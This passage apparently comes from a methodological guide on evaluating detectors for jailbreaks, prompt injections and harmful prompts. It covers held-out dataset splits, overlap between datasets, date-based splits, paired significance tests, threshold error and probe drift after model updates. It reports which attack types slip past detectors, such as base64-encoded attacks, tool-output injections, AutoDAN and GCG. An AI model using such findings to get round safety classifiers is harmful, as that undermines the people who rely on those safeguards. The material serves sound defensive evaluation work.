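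| Sources | performance on prompts collected elsewhere |
| Dates | performance on later prompts, including reused templates |

Holding out attack types, as Hawkins and colleagues did with jailbreaks, can give very different results for each type. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into parts, but only 18.2% of attacks written in encodings such as base64. Its training data included neither type. The overall accuracy of about 75% depends on the test set having 300 encoded attacks and 180 split ones. Swapping those numbers would raise accuracy by about 7 points, so it makes sense to report each type separately.

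The same study added 24 examples of these two types to the training data and tested on attacks built from different templates. Accuracy on these attacks rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, almost the same as on attacks that reused the templates (97.2%). But in another test, accuracy on harmless instructions in encodings new to the classifier fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, apparently because it had learned to flag encoded text whatever the text asked for. The template test couldn't reveal this because it had no encoded benign prompts.

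Unseen attack types are sometimes easy to catch. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and reports recall of at least 99.9% on every one, with no false positives. But only the attacks were held out by family, so the false positive rate doesn't measure how the detector would treat benign prompts from a new source.

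### Fomin's test with whole datasets held out

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* is the most detailed study of this problem. It covers 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract secrets. Merging Gandalf into Mosscap leaves 17 datasets to hold out, of which six are entirely harmful, five are entirely benign and six are mixed.

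Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and evaluated them with ordinary stratified five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. For the second method, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset.

| Model | AUROC, five-fold | AUROC, datasets held out | Published gap, points |
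|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gap in the last row should be about 16.9 points, based on the two AUROCs beside it. The four probes perform almost equally well in cross-validation, but their held-out results differ clearly.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the entire dataset was missing from training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

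| Dataset | Share harmful | Familiar dataset | Dataset held out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples, so small gaps could be due to chance. The deepset gap, for example, amounts to about three of the 116 prompts in its test set. The large gaps are much too big to explain this way. For Enron, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, which would make the probe useless as a filter for office email.

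Results on a dataset left out of training are also hard to predict. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while the smallest Qwen probe detected none. Among datasets of plainly harmful requests, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench.

### Why single-class datasets invite a shortcut

If every Enron email is benign and every Mosscap prompt is an attack, a classifier can label both correctly by recognising which dataset each came from. About 61% of Fomin's prompts are in single-class datasets like these, and two of the mixed datasets are more than 90% harmful.

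Suppose a classifier knows only which dataset each prompt comes from, and uses that dataset's share of harmful prompts as its score. Based on the published counts, this shortcut would give it an accuracy of about 90% and an AUROC of about 0.97. An AUROC of 0.996 on this collection is therefore much weaker evidence that a classifier can recognize harmful prompts than it seems.

The activations contain the information needed for this shortcut. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

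This doesn't prove the shortcut causes the gap. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them barely changed the results. Six other attempts to fix the problem on the Llama probe, including class balancing, changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.4 points. Source and harmfulness may be partly entangled in the activations, as Fomin suggests, or the new datasets may contain harder attacks.

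### Does merging scores explain the gap?

AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class. Fomin got an AUROC of 0.912 by merging the scores from all 17 held-out datasets, each scored by a different probe. Merging scores from different probes can lower the AUROC, just as merging folds can. Based on the published counts, about 98% of the harmful-benign pairs used to compute that AUROC have scores from two different probes.

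The paper doesn't specify whether the five-fold AUROC came from merged scores or an average over folds. This probably matters little, since the five random training sets are nearly alike and the official test sets gave almost the same AUROC, 0.997. The held-out probes differ more from one another. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav, which suggests their scores aren't on quite the same scale. The share of harmful prompts in training also varies with the dataset left out, which can lower a merged AUROC further, though Fomin's class weights should remove most of this effect.

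The AUROCs for individual mixed datasets don't depend on merging, because each comes from a single probe. They ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for safeguard, and differences in scale between probes can't explain BIPIA's poor result. The accuracy gaps don't depend on merging either, although a badly placed threshold can widen them. For jayavibhav, using the default threshold of 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one point, so the threshold probably doesn't explain most of its 25-point drop.

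Fomin also reports an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points for the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, and 41.1 points with BIPIA included. The second average can't be for the main probe. That probe's accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%, so its gap there is at most 36.9 points, which is too small to raise the average to 41.1. Both averages may come from another version of the probe.

The drop on unfamiliar datasets is real, but merging could account for part of the 8.4 points. Comparing the AUROC within each mixed dataset under both procedures would test this directly.

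Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, avoids the problem by holding out one attack source and one benign source together. Each test set then contains both classes, so its AUROC can be computed from a single classifier. Six attack sources and four benign sources give 24 pairs for direct attacks, and Fomin's single-class datasets would give 30. Narendra first checks the sources for overlap, accepting one only if at most 5% of its prompts share a run of 13 words with other sources of the same class and at most 5% have a close paraphrase in those sources. A small leak remains because Narendra chooses which layer of the model to use from results combined over all the pairs, so every source influences the choice.

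### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the held-out AUROC of 0.912. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval uses DeLong's method, which treats the prompts as independent and accounts only for variation from drawing different prompts from the same datasets.

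With 105,000 prompts, that chance variation is about ±0.002. The gap between the two ways of splitting is 0.084, roughly 40 times as large. An interval around the five-fold result of 0.996 would be at least as narrow and wouldn't come close to 0.912. Collecting more prompts from the same sources would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centered near 0.996, which is too high if the aim is to predict performance on a new source.

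Even the interval around 0.912 doesn't show what to expect from the next dataset. The variation between the 17 datasets matters much more for that than the number of prompts.

### Overlap between datasets

Testing on a held-out dataset works only if its prompts don't also appear in the datasets used to develop the detector. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three, for 12 transfers. They compared a standard classifier with a simpler method that flags a prompt if it is closer to typical harmful prompts than to typical benign ones. They found that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share prompt texts, so some test prompts in the transfers between those two had been used to develop the detectors.

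| Transfers | Standard classifier, mean accuracy | Prototype method, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two with shared texts | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| The other ten | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| All twelve | 70.3% | 71.9% |

Excluding the two affected transfers increases the prototype method's lead from 1.6 to 1.9 points but lowers both averages by about four points. The excluded transfers were the only ones with accuracy above 80%. Shared texts may not be the only reason for their high accuracy, since both datasets contain synthetic attacks based on tactics collected from real conversations. Deleting only the shared texts would have helped separate the two explanations.

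Some of the scores on the other transfers may be low because the datasets define "harmful" differently. BeaverTails, for instance, labels a question together with its answer, while WildGuardMix labels the prompt alone. The prototype method's lead also comes partly from where its threshold falls. It had a lower mean false positive rate than the classifier (32.6% against 47.3%) but missed more harmful inputs (26.1% against 16.7%), and its mean AUROC was only 0.0055 higher.

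Anyone testing a detector that someone else trained can't choose the split, but can sometimes search the training data for the test prompts. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's public training data. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across all the detectors Liu tested, the ranking on BIPIA was essentially unrelated to the ranking on AgentDojo.

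But overlap doesn't always raise the score. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but as short standalone prompts. When Liu hid these instructions inside the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. The format of the training examples apparently mattered more than the wording of the attacks.

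### Splitting by date

Splitting by date matches deployment most closely. The developer picks a cutoff date, trains the classifier and sets its threshold on earlier prompts, and tests it on later ones.

Using prompts from February to December 2023, Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the next nine, during which its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Over the whole test period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining every week raised that to 99.7%, whether the new training labels came from people or from the previous week's detector.

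Retraining the detector on its own labels worked only with enough initial data. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human-labelled prompts instead of a month, the detector that labelled its own data couldn't reach an FPR of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained weekly on correct labels.

The detector was much worse at catching unfamiliar kinds of attack. When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on jailbreaks from two automated methods that don't appear in the dataset, it caught only 9% of those from AutoDAN and 12% of those from GCG. A static split doesn't measure how well a classifier handles attackers who adapt to it, so Liu treats detection rates on fixed attacks as upper bounds.

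Reused exploits help explain why weekly retraining did so well on the main dataset. Once one of the 76 exploits appears, the sampling procedure can keep drawing it for months, so many test prompts repeat an exploit already in the training data. This may be realistic, since users also copy popular jailbreaks, but it means the 99.7% mostly measures how well the detector recognises known exploits. Reporting the TPR separately for exploits that first appeared after the latest retraining would show how well the detector catches new ones.

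## Fixed evaluation subsets and paired comparisons

Cross-validation and random splitting are useful for comparing ways to train a classifier. To choose between finished classifiers, an evaluator needs only a fixed evaluation subset, a single list of test prompts that every classifier scores. The evaluator can then compare two classifiers prompt by prompt, and can add new ones later without rerunning the old ones.

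### Building the subset

1. Before looking at any classifier's results, write down the sources, the number of harmful and benign prompts to take from each, the exclusions and the seed.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates from the pool, along with any prompts that appear in the public training data of the classifiers.
3. Draw the prompts once, at random within each class and source.
4. Publish the identifiers, the labels and a checksum.
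5. Keep the subset out of training, tuning and threshold selection.
6. Run every classifier on the whole subset and save its score for each prompt.

A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if even one character changes, so two teams can use it to confirm that they have the same prompts. Publishing only the seed isn't enough, because the same seed can produce a different list after someone reorders the dataset or updates the sampling software. Row numbers also stop matching when the dataset is reordered, so it is safer to compute each identifier from the prompt's text. Taking the first N prompts in a file is repeatable, but many files are sorted by topic or source, so those prompts may not represent the whole file.

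In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept their training, threshold-setting and test prompts free of identical texts, but still found eight pairs across these sets that differed only in capitalization and spacing.

A fixed subset can also save a lot of computation. *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of prompt security, tested 1,662 combinations of language model, attack and defence. Its 100 fixed prompts required 166,200 model outputs, and 300 would have required almost half a million.

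The drawback is that any flaws in the subset, such as 20 wrong labels, affect every paper that uses it, so agreement between those papers is weak evidence that the result is right. Developers also tend to keep changes that raise their score on a well-known subset, which gradually tunes their classifiers to it even if they never train on it. This can happen with any frozen benchmark, such as PIDS-Bench for prompt injection detectors. A good safeguard is to draw a second subset by the same rule, keep it private and use it rarely. If scores rise on the public subset but not on the private one, developers have probably tuned to the public one.

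### Random prompts or difficult ones

To choose their 100 prompts, Hong and colleagues first used seed 42 to draw 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful requests (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench). They sent all 300 to 29 language models, with no attack or defence added, and seven automated judges rated the responses. Hong and colleagues then ranked the prompts by how often each produced a harmful response. They kept the top 50 for testing defences, because models often answer those prompts, and the bottom 50 for testing attacks, because models usually refuse them.

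The harmful-response rates published for the two halves are probably rates of safe responses. Hong and colleagues report that the plain requests drew harmful responses 89.3% of the time in the high half and 46.4% in the low half. But an earlier version of their paper gives results for 29 models on the same three benchmarks, and the harmful-response rates there average about 29%. The lowest 50 prompts can't have a higher average than all 300. AIR-Bench also had the highest rate of harmful responses in the earlier results, yet it supplies 34 of the 50 prompts in the low half. Mislabelled safe-response rates would explain both inconsistencies, so anyone who uses only one half should check whether it drew more or fewer harmful responses than the other.

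Whichever half is which, the subset allows a fair comparison of two attacks on the same prompts. It doesn't show how often an attack would succeed on the original 300, because the 200 prompts in the middle could not be selected, and reweighting can't correct for their absence. An evaluator who wants to include more of the difficult prompts can sample them at a higher but known rate. For example, they could take every difficult prompt and one in five of the others, then count each of those others five times. Evaluating a classifier also requires benign prompts, which this subset doesn't include.

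Selecting prompts by difficulty is riskier when the classifiers being compared determine what counts as difficult. In the example of A and B, suppose both catch 172 of the 200 harmful prompts, A alone catches another 12, B alone catches another 6, and neither catches the last 10.

| Harmful prompts kept | Number | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 92% | 89% |
| Those that at least one classifier missed | 28 | 43% | 21% |
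| Those that A missed | 16 | 0% | 38% |

Keeping only the prompts that classifier A or B missed increases A's lead from 3 points to 21 without adding any evidence. Keeping only the prompts that A missed puts B ahead. Selecting prompts that a third classifier missed would be fairer, but would still disadvantage any classifier that resembles the third. A random subset avoids these problems, so it is the better default.

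### Comparing A and B prompt by prompt

The full results for A and B, with the benign prompts included, are:

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 172 | 12 |
| Flagged only by A | 12 | 18 |
| Flagged only by B | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged by neither | 10 | 1,966 |
| Total | 200 | 2,000 |
| Gap between A and B | 3.0 points of TPR | 0.7 points of FPR |
| Paired 95% interval | −1.1 to 7.1 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
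| Unpaired 95% interval | −2.7 to 8.7 | 0.04 to 1.36 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.24 | 0.004 |

Prompts on which A and B agree can't show which one has the higher rate. Only 18 harmful prompts separate them. If A and B had the same true TPR, each of those 18 would be equally likely to be A's catch or B's, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

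p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, 1/2)

b is the number of prompts that only A flags, and c is the number that only B flags. Eighteen coin tosses split 12 to 6 or more unevenly 24% of the time, so the difference in TPR could easily be chance. The benign prompts split 18 to 4, and 22 tosses split at least that unevenly only 0.4% of the time. Some software uses a chi-squared approximation, which gives a p-value of 0.16 instead of 0.24 for the harmful prompts, but the exact test is better with so few disagreements.

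The p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so an evaluator should also report an interval. This requires the standard error, which is an estimate of how much the gap would vary between random samples of n prompts:

gap = (b − c) / n

paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error

For the harmful prompts, the standard error is √(18 − 36/200) / 200, or 2.1 points. The interval is approximate, especially when b and c are small.

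A reader who knows only the two TPRs has to treat them as if they came from separate sets of prompts:

unpaired standard error = √(TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) / n + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B) / n)

For the benign prompts, the same formula works with FPRs. The paired intervals are about 30% narrower than the unpaired ones, roughly the improvement you would get from doubling the number of prompts. Pairing helps because A and B tend to miss the same attacks. They both catch the same 172 harmful prompts, but this overlap would be about 164 if their misses were unrelated.

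The p-value depends on which prompts each classifier catches as well as on the totals. With A catching 184 harmful prompts and B 178, p would be 0.03 if A caught everything B did plus six more. If the two had no misses in common, A would catch 22 prompts that B missed, B would catch 16 that A missed, and p would be 0.42. Papers should therefore publish the paired counts or, better, each classifier's decision on every prompt.

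An evaluator should also test the two classes separately. On accuracy over all 2,200 prompts, only A is right on 16 and only B is right on 24, which gives a p-value of 0.27. The clear difference in false alarms doesn't show up in this result because the extra harmful prompts A catches partly offset it.

B very likely raises fewer false alarms on prompts like these, but it is unclear whether A catches more attacks, which matters for choosing between them. At the measured rates and a prevalence of 1%, A would raise 23 extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches. That number would be about 10 if A's true lead in TPR were 7 points. If its true lead were zero, A would raise more false alarms without catching any more attacks.

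All these formulas treat the prompts as independent. If eight of the 12 attacks that only A caught use the same template, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, and p = 0.24 is too low. The test also compares only these trained versions of A and B, so it doesn't show which training method would do better with another seed.

### Paired intervals for other scores

An evaluator can use a paired bootstrap to compare two classifiers on a score such as F1 or AUROC. They draw prompts from the subset at random, with replacement, score both classifiers on that sample, and record the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the classifiers.

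Hong and colleagues used 10,000 such draws from their 100 prompts to compare defences. One defence, GradSafe, reduced successful attacks by 1.3 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.2. They could detect such a small effect with 100 prompts because they tested each prompt on about 100 combinations of model and attack.

But this interval accounts only for the choice of prompts. With another defence, RPO, successful attacks rose by 3.2 points (interval 2.1 to 4.3) when scored by the main judge, but fell by 2.0 points (interval 0.7 to 3.5) when scored by a cruder judge that only checks for refusal phrases. Both intervals exclude zero, yet whether the defence appears to help depends on the judge. Errors in a classifier's test labels could cause the same problem, and the bootstrap wouldn't reveal it.

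### Choosing thresholds fairly

A has a higher FPR than B at the thresholds used here, so it may catch more attacks only because its threshold is set to flag more prompts. An evaluator can check by raising A's threshold until A flags 16 of the 2,000 benign prompts, as B does. If A still catches more harmful prompts than B's 178, it performs better than B at the same FPR on this subset.

One fair method is to set both classifiers' thresholds on validation data by the same rule, such as flagging 1% of benign prompts, and keep them fixed for the test. A developer would deploy the classifiers this way, so the test results include any error in the thresholds. The two false positive rates will usually differ somewhat on the test prompts, so the evaluator has to report both the true and false positive rates for each classifier.

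An evaluator can also set the thresholds so that both classifiers have the same FPR on the test prompts, which leaves only the TPRs to compare. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it uses the test data to choose the thresholds. McNemar's test assumes the thresholds were fixed in advance, so its p-value will tend to be too small. A bootstrap that chooses both thresholds again in each resample would include the extra uncertainty from choosing them.

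Default thresholds are fair only if the aim is to choose a product to install without adjusting it.

### The error in a threshold

A threshold that gives an FPR of exactly 1% on validation data can have a different FPR on new prompts. Suppose a developer scores 300 benign validation prompts, sets the threshold at the third-highest score, and flags anything that scores at least that high. The classifier flags 3 of the 300, or 1%.

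We can find the likely range of the true FPR by replacing each validation prompt's score with the share of all benign prompts that score at least as high. If the validation prompts are a random sample and there are no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true FPR is the third-smallest of the 300 shares, so it follows a Beta(3, 298) distribution. Its mean is 3/301, or about 1%, but its 95% range is roughly 0.2% to 2.4%. The true FPR has a 6% chance of being more than twice the target.

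In general, setting the threshold at the k-th highest of n benign scores gives a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For a target of 1%:

| Benign validation prompts | Threshold | 95% range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3rd-highest score | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th-highest score | 0.7% to 1.3% |

With 300 prompts, a developer can't even aim for an FPR of 0.1%, because flagging a single one is already 0.33%.

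This error also affects comparisons between classifiers. If classifier A's threshold happens to give a true FPR of 2% and classifier B's gives 0.5%, A will probably catch more attacks even if both rank prompts equally well. Setting both thresholds on the same validation prompts helps only if the benign prompts that score high with A also tend to score high with B.

### Frozen thresholds after a model update

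The Beta distribution applies only if nothing changes after the developer sets the threshold. A probe depends on the activations of the language model it protects, so an update to that model can shift every score. To measure the effect of such updates, Shire and Kim trained linear probes and set each threshold for a 1% FPR, using 1,000 benign prompts in the first phase and 5,000 in the second. They then replaced the language model with an updated version and kept the same probe, threshold and prompts. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons.

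The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. These are some of the results:

| Model update | Test data | FPR multiplied by | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | 0.970 | 0.967 |
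| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the mean FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is an average over many random divisions of the benign prompts, so it doesn't equal the ratio of these two means.) When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to restore the 1% FPR, the TPR was 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update, so the doubled TPR at the old threshold didn't show that the probe had become better at catching attacks. If 1% of prompts were harmful, leaving the threshold alone would have cut precision from 28% to 5%.

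AUROC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged but pushes more benign prompts over the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores account for most of the effect. In the second phase, a simple model based on these two numbers predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases.

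They also compared ways to detect large changes in FPR, using 156 cases from the first phase, each a probe on one layer of one model. A rule based on drops in AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases where the FPR had at least doubled or halved. Comparing how many stored benign prompts scored above the threshold before and after the update detected 93.6% of those cases, with false alarms in 11.4% of the others.

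The developer can fix this without new labels by scoring the stored benign prompts with the updated model and setting the threshold again. This brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine first-phase comparisons.

Some kinds of update may be safer than others. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase comparisons but in only two of the nine second-phase comparisons. Most first-phase updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, while most second-phase updates were between models that already did so. However, Shire and Kim also used a different input format in the second phase, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of update. They trained the probes themselves and didn't test any deployed system.

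A probe's saved scores on a fixed evaluation subset are valid only for one version of the protected model. After that model is updated, the evaluator has to score the subset again and reset the threshold using benign prompts outside the subset. A guard that reads only the prompt's text isn't affected by these updates, although its scores can shift when its developers retrain it.

### Comparing a yes/no guard with a tunable classifier

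Some released guards return only a yes or no, so an evaluator can't change their operating point and has to adjust the other classifier. The evaluator measures the guard's FPR on benign validation prompts and sets the tunable classifier's threshold to match it on the same prompts. Both then classify the fixed evaluation subset, and the evaluator uses a paired table to compare which harmful prompts each one flags. If no threshold matches the guard's FPR exactly, it is best to report results at the two thresholds whose FPRs are closest above and below it.

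Fomin's comparison of a linear probe with Prompt Guard 2 shows how much matching can matter. Prompt Guard 2 produces a score, but Fomin used the model only at its default threshold. The probe's scores came from the test that held out whole datasets.

| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2, FPR 0.4% | Probe at threshold 0.5, FPR 6.8% | Probe at matched FPR, 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
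| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Extraction attacks | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

At its default threshold, the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on three of the four types, but it also flags 17 times as many benign prompts. At the same FPR, it is ahead only on plainly harmful requests. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched FPR, but in these results Prompt Guard 2 is ahead.

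The result is different at a higher FPR of 3.0%, the rate at which Llama Guard flagged benign prompts. At that rate, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. Llama Guard was still far ahead on plainly harmful requests, catching 97.4% to the probe's 63.9%. The probe is therefore a reasonable choice for catching jailbreaks at an FPR of 3% but a poor one at 0.4%.

An AUROC calculated from yes/no answers equals the balanced accuracy, which for Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks is (48.5% + 99.6%) / 2, or 0.74. Comparing this with an AUROC calculated from the probe's full range of scores would unfairly favor the probe.

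The choice of benign prompts also affects a matched comparison. Fomin matched the FPRs on about 41,000 prompts from five benign datasets, enough to make random error in the threshold small. But Enron emails, only a quarter of those prompts, caused about 63% of the probe's false alarms at the default threshold. The matched threshold probably had to be very high mainly because of these emails. For a chatbot that rarely receives office email, a lower threshold might give the same 0.4% FPR and catch more attacks. The evaluator should therefore match the FPRs on benign prompts like those the classifier will receive.

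## What the standard deviation across runs measures

Researchers who compare ways of training a classifier usually repeat the training several times and report each score as a mean with a "±", such as an F1 of 0.965 ± 0.003. The second number is normally the standard deviation across runs, which measures how much the score varies between runs. It reflects only what the researchers changed between runs, so a very small value can mean either that the method is reliable or that almost everything stayed fixed.

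### What changes between runs

Five things can change:

- the training prompts
- the test prompts
- the benign subset, if the researchers undersample
- the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it goes through the training prompts
- the text that a guard model generates before its verdict, if it picks words at random

Random sampling can make a guard's results vary between runs even without retraining. Suppose a guard writes out its reasoning with randomly sampled words, and is equally likely to flag or miss each of 20 of the 200 harmful prompts. Its TPR then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across repeated runs on the same prompts. A guard with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, has almost none of this variation.

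| Design | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random splitting | training prompts, test prompts, usually starting parameters and order | the pool and its labels |
| One pass of k-fold cross-validation | training prompts, test prompts | the pool, its labels and its class balance |
| Several seeds on a fixed split | starting parameters, order | training prompts, test prompts |
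| Repeated undersampling with a finished classifier | benign test prompts | the classifier, harmful test prompts |
| Repeated passes with a guard that samples text | generated text | the classifier, all test prompts |

Any of these designs could give "± 0.003", but the numbers wouldn't be comparable.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports results for a guard called ARBITER over three seeds. The standard deviations of its F1 for classifying prompts range from 0.10 to 1.08 points, and the paper concludes that ARBITER is stable across seeds. These results suggest that another seed would give a similar F1 on the same benchmarks, but they don't show how F1 would change on other prompts. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six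 times the measured value, so the true value behind a measured 0.10 could be 0.6.

A classifier's score can have a small standard deviation across folds and still be much lower on held-out data. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, a random forest had an F1 of 0.908 ± 0.007 over five folds but only 0.781 on 281 prompts from conversations held out at the start, a drop of about 18 standard deviations.

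Most of the drop comes from the change in class balance. The published scores imply that about half the prompts in the folds were jailbreaks, compared with 61 of the 281 held-out prompts (22%). The FPR barely changed (about 8.7% in the folds and 7.7% on the held-out prompts), but precision fell from 0.91 to 0.75, as expected from the precision formula. Every fold had roughly the same balance, so the spread between folds couldn't include the effect of changing it.

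Recall also fell, from 90% to 82%. The detector's four inputs come from language models that the researchers trained on the same conversations they later divided into folds. The cross-validation apparently repeated only the last stage of training, so any overfitting in the first stage would have affected all five folds.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

A "±" can stand for three different quantities. The standard deviation s describes the difference between single runs, and it doesn't shrink as researchers add more of them. The standard error estimates how far the mean score is likely to be from its true value. For J independent runs, it is

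standard error = s / √J

A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.05 for 30.

If a paper reports "± 0.003" without explanation, the spread between its runs could be any of these:

| If ± 0.003 is | Standard deviation, 3 runs | Standard deviation, 30 runs |
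|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| the standard error | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| half the width of a 95% interval | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The formula for the standard error requires independent runs. Runs that reuse one dataset aren't independent, and the error this causes can be large.

### Why more runs stop helping

Suppose the score in each run has variance V, and any two runs have correlation ρ. Runs on the same pool are correlated because an unusually easy pool raises the score in all of them. The variance of the sum of J scores is J·V, plus ρ·V for each of the J(J − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean:

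variance of the mean = V/J + ρ·V·(J − 1)/J = V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The second part shrinks as J grows, but the first part, ρ·V, stays the same. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance is still a fifth of a single run's variance even with a million runs.

The correlation also makes the runs more alike than independent runs would be. The sample variance s² averages V × (1 − ρ), which is less than V. Dividing s² by J therefore starts from a number that is too small and omits the part of the variance that does not shrink as J grows.

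### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

By the two formulas above, the variance of the mean equals the average value of s² times 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). Multiplying s² by this factor would therefore give a correct estimate of the variance of the mean, but ρ is unknown, and one pool isn't enough to estimate it well.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, get around this with an approximation. They assume that the error on a test example depends on the example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples are in the training set. Two random test sets are then correlated only because they share examples, and the correlation is the test share, n_test / (n_test + n_train). This makes ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to n_test / n_train, so the corrected standard error is

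standard error = s × √(1/J + n_test / n_train)

For 30 runs with an 80/20 split, 1/J is 0.033 and n_test / n_train is 0.25, so the corrected standard error is √(0.033 + 0.25) = 0.53 standard deviations. The naive standard error is √0.033 = 0.18 standard deviations, so the correction almost triples it.

| Runs at 80/20 | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 s | 0.67 s |
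| 10 | 0.32 s | 0.59 s |
| 30 | 0.18 s | 0.53 s |
| 100 | 0.10 s | 0.51 s |
| no limit | 0 | 0.50 s |

Going from 10 runs to 100 cuts the naive standard error by more than two thirds, but the corrected one by only about 14%.

The correction can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Suppose a developer retrains A and B on the same 30 stratified splits of the 200 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, and calculates A's lead in TPR for each split. The lead averages 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The naive standard error is 0.77 points, so the lead is nearly four standard errors (p = 0.0005). The corrected standard error is 2.2 points, which gives p = 0.19.

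The corrected figure is close to the 2.1 points from the paired comparison on the same 200 harmful prompts, which makes sense because reshuffling the pool adds no new prompts. The corrected figure also comes from a paired comparison, since the example uses the standard deviation of the differences.

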